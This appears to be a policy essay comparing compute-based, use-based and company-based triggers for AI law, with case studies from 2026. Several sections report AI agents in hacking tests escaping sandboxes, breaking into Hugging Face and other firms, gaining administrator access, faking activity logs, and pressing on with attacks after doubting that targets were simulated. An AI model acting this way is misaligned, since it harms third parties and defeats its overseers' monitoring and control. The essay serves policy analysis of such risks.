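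Operating conditions can also change without a new model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company retrained the biology classifier in August to allow more everyday questions about health and education, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. The retrained classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The 85 per cent figure measures how often the safeguard intervened, not how much danger it let through, but a regulator who had assessed Fable 5 in June would still have needed to reassess it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' refusal scores changed from one day to the next, and interprets this as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around them.

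There is less evidence that tools make a model more dangerous. The clearest comparison in Anthropic's June announcement comes from a card game, Slay the Spire, where being able to keep notes in files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's. If the same holds for harmful tasks, tests without tools will understate the danger most for the strongest models. In biology, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins when it had specialised software and no human help, but Anthropic gave no result for the model without the software.

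The September version of Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 suggests that better tools can only partly make up for a model's weaknesses. Testers found that the model planned poorly, misread some scientific findings and rarely produced new ideas. Better prompts and a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) reduced these faults somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. Partly for this reason, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

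All these controls depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can change its tools and remove its safeguards. SecureBio found the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models, and warns that these safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post on developers' safety plans, describes misuse through a company's own service as a smaller problem than theft or misaligned behaviour.

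### High-risk settings and the would-be attacker

Newsom's objection about high-risk environments is strongest for a small model that helps run an electricity grid. A malfunction could cut power to millions of people, but SB 1047 would have excluded the model because it took too little compute to train. A list of sectors that includes critical infrastructure, like the EU's, can cover such a model.

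A list of high-risk sectors is poorly suited to catching misuse. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, at home and under an ordinary account, is not working in any high-risk sector. The list would also miss a cyberattack on the grid, because it covers the grid operator's software, not the attacker's. Adding "biological research" or "cybersecurity" would bring in honest laboratories and security firms, which declare what they do, but it would still miss attackers who hide their work.

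A use labeled low-risk can also involve dangerous permissions. Reporters paraphrasing the veto gave customer service as an example of a low-risk activity for a large model. That label is fair if the system only answers questions about refunds, but if the system passes open-ended questions to a general model, or can run code with access to the company's network, the label is a poor guide to what a user or a fault could make it do.

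Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase and supported the bill, thinks that restricting AI by function cannot prevent catastrophe, because people can quickly put a general model to any use. He also calls the danger itself a property of the model. The Fable and Mythos results don't support that stronger claim, since the same model presented very different risks to the public under different safeguards, but they do support his view that the developer is best placed to act, at least while it controls the model.

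Rules on access and safeguards can cover the chatbot that a list of sectors misses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving answers with both harmful and harmless uses only to verified users. Verification would supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing, though a verified identity does not prove good intentions. Anthropic now does something similar. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for the less restricted version through programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

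On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department also began requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. The government acted because it was concerned about particular models, not because of the customer's sector or a fixed amount of compute. It lifted the restriction on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity.

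The order applied to general models, but very crudely. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, argues that such controls hurt defenders more than attackers, because skilled attackers had already combined other models into capable systems, while many defenders relied on the one they had lost. This is a good objection to controls based on nationality, but a weaker one to a scheme that gives verified defenders more access than the public.

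### The burden on harmless uses

Newsom complained about "basic functions", and Mowshowitz replies that SB 1047 "does not restrict functions at all". The bill's text largely supports this. Its ban depended on the risk a model posed, not on what a customer did with it, so a business that used a released model to summarise meetings would have had no duties under that rule.

The bill's audits and reporting duties continued after release, so Mowshowitz overstates the point by adding that a developer whose model passes is "in the clear". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the safety protocols had to cover a model's whole life cycle, including a full shutdown, which would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Linklaters' *A delicate balance California governor rejects landmark AI safety bill* interprets the veto as an objection to applying the same standards however low the risk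 of a particular deployment. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests how a shutdown could affect harmless uses, since people who used it for ordinary work lost access for nearly three weeks over a dispute about hacking.

The burden of paperwork is easier to defend. If testing and audits cost a developer $10 million a year for a model that answers a billion requests a day, the cost is about three thousandths of a cent per request. A law based on use, by contrast, requires every deployer to work out whether it is covered and keep its own records. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on an existing example, an order from Newsom that requires companies seeking state contracts in California to document all their uses of generative AI. Basic functions may therefore face more paperwork under the approach the veto message favoured.

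Safeguards can also directly reduce a model's performance on harmless tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 outscored Fable 5.1 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two models share the same weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. SB 1047 did not prescribe classifiers, but a developer that had to prevent critical harm would probably have used something like them.

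Newsom's complaint is strongest here, and basing safeguards on operating conditions would address it better than basing them on sectors. If a company uses a large model only to sort invoices, with no open-ended questions, no internet access and no power to act on the results, a biology classifier protects nobody, and the developer could safely switch it off for that customer. If the same company later gives all its staff a chat window to the model, the developer no longer has that reason to switch the classifier off, even though the sector and the model haven't changed.

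## Harm that arises before or outside any intended use

Laws like Colorado's apply once a company uses a system for a task such as reviewing job applications. Harm can start before that, while a developer is training or testing a model or when only the developer's staff use it. It can also come from uses the developer didn't intend, after someone steals the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) or the developer publishes them.

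A rule triggered by training compute can apply before training starts, but only to models above a compute threshold, while a rule triggered by use usually cannot apply until there is a customer.

### Training and testing

The best-documented case of 2026 began in a training run at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training a research model it never planned to release. Many of the training tasks gave the AI agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but on 12 May an agent left a message for others in a shared system, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. After repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

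Starting on 10 July, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied some private test data into a public collection. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) added on 28 July that the models had also used accounts at four other services. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

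Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability and had not extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It found that the system it uses now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

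The agents also seldom gave up on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model had entered real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

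| Model under test | Consequences outside the test | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Break-ins at outside organisations | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company lost user data and credentials, and some records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems ran malicious software, and a security company's database was exposed | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
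| Internal research model | A break-in at one company | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first saw these cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its view in September, after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 worried the company most. When researchers replayed its case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two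 newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed one soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported that Google had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests. Separately, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

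These incidents were far from catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no injuries, and the models' actions were aimed at getting test answers rather than causing damage. But the incidents show that a model can attack third parties before it has any customers.

A use trigger like Colorado's would not have applied to any of them, since a hacking test isn't used to make decisions about anyone's job or loan. Hugging Face was not using the models that attacked it, so its sector would not have mattered either.

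A compute trigger could have applied months earlier if the models were above its threshold, which is doubtful for Anthropic's cases. If Nesov's guess about Opus 4.5 to 4.8 is right, the models in two of the four cases fall below California's threshold. One of these is the Opus 4.7 case, whose impact Anthropic called the most serious of the first three.

### The Hugging Face case under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's current law on large models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty applies only if the model exceeds the law's compute threshold and the event fits one of four descriptions.

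| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face case fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

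The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part of this definition soon after the breach, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, though the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They also thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to establish, because the financial harm was limited and mass harm remained remote.

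KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute doesn't quite support either point. Deception can be reportable without an injury, and the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke that deception. Some of the agents' conduct also took place in training runs rather than evaluations.

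Later evidence makes the case for reporting stronger than it was in July. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's independent investigation, agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving whoever monitors them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the routes to catastrophe. Still, stealing test answers is a long way from causing 50 deaths, and an official could reasonably decide that the increase in risk was not "material".

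At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office did not change its position after OpenAI and METR published their full findings 16 days later. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

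Accounts of the obstacle differ, perhaps because "threshold" is also the usual word for the compute line. Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the compute line. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" when the law passed, and the word could refer to compute as well.

The state's own statements point to the definition of an incident. The spokesperson's explanation concerned the kind of event, not the size of the model. On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked for advice on updating the definition to cover the incidents that developers had recently reported. The resulting report recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which does not mention the compute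 threshold.

Under the state's reading, then, the definition alone was enough to exclude the case. It is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it, because OpenAI said only that the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and did not disclose the training compute for either. McCandlish works for a competitor and may not know the figures.

SB 53 requires reports only for incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and encourages them for smaller models. If both OpenAI models were below that threshold, a wider definition of an incident would still not have made the breach reportable. The law also treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute. On a literal reading, a model that escapes halfway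 through its training is not yet a frontier model.

The fourth description fits Anthropic's cases less well than OpenAI's, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. Anthropic reported nothing that would meet the other three descriptions.

Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. But that bill had a cost threshold as well as the same compute threshold, so whether he is right depends on the same undisclosed totals. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

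A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. It also exempts these reports from California's public records law. OpenAI's voluntary post of 21 July was more detailed than SB 53 requires.

The greater benefit would have been an earlier warning. If the law had required developers to report any model that reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI had understood what its team noticed in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, nearly a month before agents entered Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena make the related point about the law's wording that an official often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the information a report is supposed to provide.

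According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for advanced models includes no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers a research prototype that was never placed on the market.

### Internal use

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, or use one that the company never releases. It will often be the most capable model in existence and run with fewer safeguards than released models have, on the same network as the company's research. It could evade the company's controls or speed up work on its successors, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

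Colorado's new law would cover such a model if the company used it to rank its own job applicants, but not if the company used it to help design the next model.

SB 53's compute trigger applies in both cases. A large frontier developer, which must also meet a revenue threshold, has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

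The duty is unusual because it applies before release, but it depends heavily on the developer's diligence. SB 53 sets no minimum content for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip assessments, or do them less thoroughly, if the assessments create reporting duties but don't have to meet any standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. METR notes that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

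Cal OES must also restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't list the reports on internal use. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it also means a worrying report could stay in an office with little power to act on it.

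The law defines deployment but not internal use, so it is unclear whether a training run or a hacking test counts as internal use. Even if both do, a quarterly summary may come too late. The agents at OpenAI went from leaving a first message to attacking another company in about two months, and the breach took a few days. A summary at the end of June could not have warned the state, because OpenAI had not yet recognised the danger.

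By late 2026 these concerns had spread well beyond specialists. Mission Local reported in September that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concluded in November that California still needs enough information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the research that produces better AI, possibly leading to very rapid progress. Newsom's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

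The Hugging Face case and Anthropic's confirm part of the worry about unreleased models, since the main model in OpenAI's case and one of the four in Anthropic's were internal research models. An outside regulator might not have known that either existed. Neither case shows a model improving itself.

### Theft of the weights

A model that took months and perhaps $100 million to train is stored as a file that can be stolen. If the model has 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is 400 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in less than an hour. A thief can then run the model on other chips without the developer's safeguards.

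A compute trigger is most useful against the theft of model weights, because security has to be in place before the weights exist. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff. A law based on use has no effect at this stage. It might apply to a stolen copy later, but a thief is unlikely to comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment.

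A compute threshold can still protect the wrong models. A thief wants the model most useful for their purpose and has to pay to run it, so an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might be a better target than an inefficient one trained with four times as much. Yet only the inefficient model exceeds California's threshold.

SB 53's reporting rule applies too late to help police recover stolen model weights. A theft becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. Theft alone does not trigger even the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which covers only critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft even if it has caused no harm. That seems clearly right, since a warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack.

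The July incident also suggests that companies need to protect model weights from the models they are testing, as well as from spies and criminals. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI afterwards restricted access to model weights and encrypted the weights of the model mainly responsible. Its public summary does not describe any agent copying weights, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out of a test.

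### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately gives up control over the setting in which the model is used, and it cannot recall the copies. Release is therefore the last point at which a rule on the developer can affect every copy.

SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases the model, but the law does not require it to wait for anyone to read the summary. The developer can often fix a problem found a week later if customers use the model through its own service. It usually can't if the model is open-weight, so a summary published at release offers much less protection in that case.

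A use trigger can still work after open release, when the developer has lost control of the model. Under Colorado's law, an employer that downloads a model to rank applicants has the same duties as one that buys access to it. The trigger works here because the employer is identifiable and its applicants are entitled to notice. It works less well against someone who downloads the same model to attack a hospital's computers, because that person is not identifiable and is unlikely to give notice.

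The compute threshold does not solve that problem either when a capable open-weight model falls below it. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, as AISI found in mid-2026, defenders have around half a year to prepare after a dangerous skill appears in a released closed model. They have longer if the developer discloses the skill before releasing the model.

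Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team was already using its own open-source models to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened.

### Testing as a setting

A defender of context-based rules can reply that testing and internal use are also settings, and that Colorado's mistake was to list too few. The 2026 incidents support this reply quite strongly. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Training compute was the same with or without these protections, so it cannot explain the difference.

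A legislature could therefore add "testing a model's ability to hack" to a list of high-risk uses. Developers would have to check that the test environment was isolated, monitor the agents while they worked and name someone with authority to stop them. OpenAI has adopted a version of these safeguards, under which staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

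It is hard to choose a trigger that depends on facts someone knows before the harm. A rule for tests "with internet access" would have missed the OpenAI case and all four of Anthropic's, because both companies believed their models had no access. But they knew they were running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so a rule based on those two facts would have covered the tests. It might not have covered the training runs in which OpenAI's agents first learned to contact one another. To include those runs, the legislature would have to cover any training in which a model can run code, which many university laboratories do.

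Narrowing the rule again requires some idea of what the model can do. Weak models also try to cheat on tests, but they cannot break out of a well-built environment. The developer runs the hacking test partly to find out whether this model can. Before that test, the available evidence comes from results for earlier models, tests of partly trained versions, and the compute planned for training.

A regulator would also need to know who was running the test. An outside partner had built the environments in Anthropic's cases, and AISI, a government body, was running the test when Mythos 5 misbehaved on the open internet. A duty that applied only to the developer's own premises might not have covered any of the five cases.

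Inspectors could not approve each test in advance because there are too many. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Its later search, which also included training and other records, covered about 481 million transcripts. A workable rule would set standing conditions for a whole class of tests and require proof, before the first run, that their isolation works. For internal use, the regulator would need different facts, such as which systems the model can change, whether it works on its own successors, and who reviews what it does. Those facts can change whenever an employee gives an agent a new permission.

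## Rules that combine, lower or replace the compute line

A legislature can combine training compute with a second criterion, lower the compute threshold, or measure something other than compute or use, such as a company's spending or the results of safety tests.

A law that combines two triggers will miss more dangerous models if it requires both than if it accepts either, but it will also catch fewer harmless ones. Suppose each trigger misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and catches 20 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both would miss 36 per cent of the dangerous models and catch 4 per cent of the harmless ones, while accepting either would miss 4 per cent and catch 36 per cent. The differences are smaller in practice because real triggers overlap, as the richest companies tend to train the largest models. SB 1047 required both high compute and high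 cost, which is the wrong choice for a law whose misses matter more than its false alarms.

### The 2025 advice on choosing a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report from June 2025, sorts thresholds into four groups, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build a model (including training compute), the model itself (such as its test results) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). The report compares them by when their values can be known, how easily they can be measured and whether an outsider can verify them. Compute does well on all three. Test results and user numbers relate more directly to harm, but they are available later and are harder to verify.

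The experts advise against thresholds based on general facts about a developer, such as its number of employees. A company with 100 staff can train a leading model, while a supermarket chain with 100,000 may train none. The experts also want the law to include a way to revise its thresholds, and to replace the measure if it stops working.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft of that report, acknowledges that an agency left to revise the rules might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, or might lack the knowledge to choose well. LawAI thinks regular reviews, fixed procedures and consistent timelines can limit both problems.

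### Compute plus revenue

SB 53, which California enacted three months after the expert report, uses developer size mainly to decide how much a developer has to do. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risk from internal use.

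Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and the company knows the figure before the year's training runs begin. But revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its models are dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train the largest model in the world and still have only SB 53's basic duties. A fast-growing company also has only those duties until the January after its revenue passes $500 million.

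SB 53's revenue test only removes duties from companies that have crossed the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if all its models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, SB 53 was the first American statute to use a compute threshold. New York's amended RAISE Act has almost the same threshold and also reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois has since enacted a law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

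AEI supports starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument about what a law should require, but it doesn't help with deciding what triggers the law. In California and New York, the trigger is a fixed compute threshold that advances in the technology have already made partly out of date.

SB 53 provides for revision. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. Orrick presented this as a response to "scope creep", since cheaper computing would push more models over the compute line. A year later, models staying below the line became the more urgent problem, after Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's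 2026 models had done so.

The department can only recommend changes. Its first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect at the start of 2028, and algorithms would have improved for another year by then. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold directly. That approach is much faster, but riskier in the way LawAI describes.

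### A presumption that officials can extend or rebut

The EU's AI Act gives officials more freedom to correct its compute threshold. As adopted in 2024, the act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The maker of a video generator, for example, could point out that it cannot write code or answer questions about pathogens. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, because the provider knows the model best and has to produce the evidence.

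The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or an estimate from the cost, time or energy used
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
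- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

These facts become available at different times. A provider knows the number of parameters before training, test results afterwards, and the number of users only after release. The Commission can demand information that outsiders cannot get, but it first has to notice that a model deserves attention. A late designation can still be useful for a model that customers reach through the provider's own service, but if the model is open-weight, people may already have downloaded thousands of copies.

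A provider cannot tell from its training plan whether the Commission will designate its model, so the designation power works best as an exception for a few unusual cases. It covers only general-purpose models, so it probably excludes specialised biological tools such as Evo 2, even though the annex mentions biological sequences.

California's SB 53 does not let state officials add models below its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer of a harmless model above the threshold cannot ask for an exemption. If officials learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone attack a power grid, they could not bring it under the law.

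### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants a federal law to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its main technical reason, which McCandlish gave, is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. The dispute became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill based on the company's policy framework.

The draft adds a second trigger for its strongest measure, blocking a model's release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. They would have 72 hours to report a model that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The department would then have to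 persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model. Compute therefore determines which models evaluators examine, but whether the government can try to block one depends on what they find.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, criticized the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post of 17 October in which he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that richer companies could absorb compliance costs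 more easily than small ones.

The argument about costs is sound. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and one of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million. If evaluations and paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would add 29 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and 0.3 per cent to that of the larger one.

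The hundredfold gap is a weaker argument. A filter has to be low enough to catch the most efficient dangerous model, and the size of the largest model doesn't help much in finding that level. If some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they are less than ten times above the proposed line, which is a reasonable margin given how much developers differ in efficiency.

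Whether start-ups would have to comply therefore depends mainly on how the draft defines a large developer. TechSpot's account mentions no minimum size, and 24/7 Wall St. describes only the compute line. In a July 2025 transparency proposal, Anthropic suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Such cutoffs would exclude nearly all young companies, but a successful one could pass $100 million in revenue quite quickly, which may be what Sacks means by "eventually".

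The objection would be strongest if the law copied SB 53's unclear wording on modified models. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B might have to count Meta's original training run toward the threshold and become a covered developer, unless the law exempted companies of its size. A size test and a separate rule for modified models would together address most of Sacks's objection. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also address it, but would exclude most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

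Safety advocates objected to the draft for a different reason, saying that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team went beyond its task, and that he had not read it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). None of this affects the case for 10^25, since a legislature could adopt the lower line and give the government much stronger powers over the models above it.

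### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change. They would select the large companies that develop the most powerful models, for instance by their spending on AI research and development, and regulate each company as a whole. Financial regulators already supervise banks this way, without deciding whether each loan is risky enough to examine.

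Much of the danger comes from how a company works. It decides who can access unreleased models, how carefully to isolate its tests and whether staff can pause an experiment, and these decisions affect every model it trains. A company-level trigger would have covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of how much compute the research model involved had used. Better algorithms don't weaken such a trigger much, because a developer that needs less compute for each model will probably spend the savings on more experiments, keeping its total spending high.

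A company's spending on AI research can be found in its accounts before it trains any particular model. A regulator can audit the figure, though the company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. The company could also split the work between subsidiaries, so the rule has to add up spending across affiliates, as SB 53 does for revenue.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a similar approach in Michigan's House Bill 4668. The bill has no compute threshold and covers any entity that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, so the bill would have covered big spenders whose models were well below both the European and the Californian thresholds. The amount of compute that $5 million buys will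 rise every year as chips become cheaper, but the $100 million criterion will probably still identify the leading companies.

A threshold based on AI spending differs from the kind of developer threshold that the California experts rejected, because a company's spending on AI is a much better guide to its models than its number of employees. It would still cause false alarms. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that has no bearing on pathogens or hacking, so the law would also have to limit the threshold to general-purpose models.

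The cases that company regulation misses are a more serious problem. A small company that distills a capable model from a rival's answers may never spend $100 million, and a thief with stolen weights spends even less. Company regulation suits dangers that begin inside the leading laboratories, but it offers little protection against others who acquire the same capabilities, unless it makes those laboratories guard their models better.

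### Tests of dangerous capability

A law could also apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network. This rule comes closest to what a legislature worries about. It would treat models that could do the same harm alike, however much compute their training used, so a distilled model would not be exempt because of its low training total.

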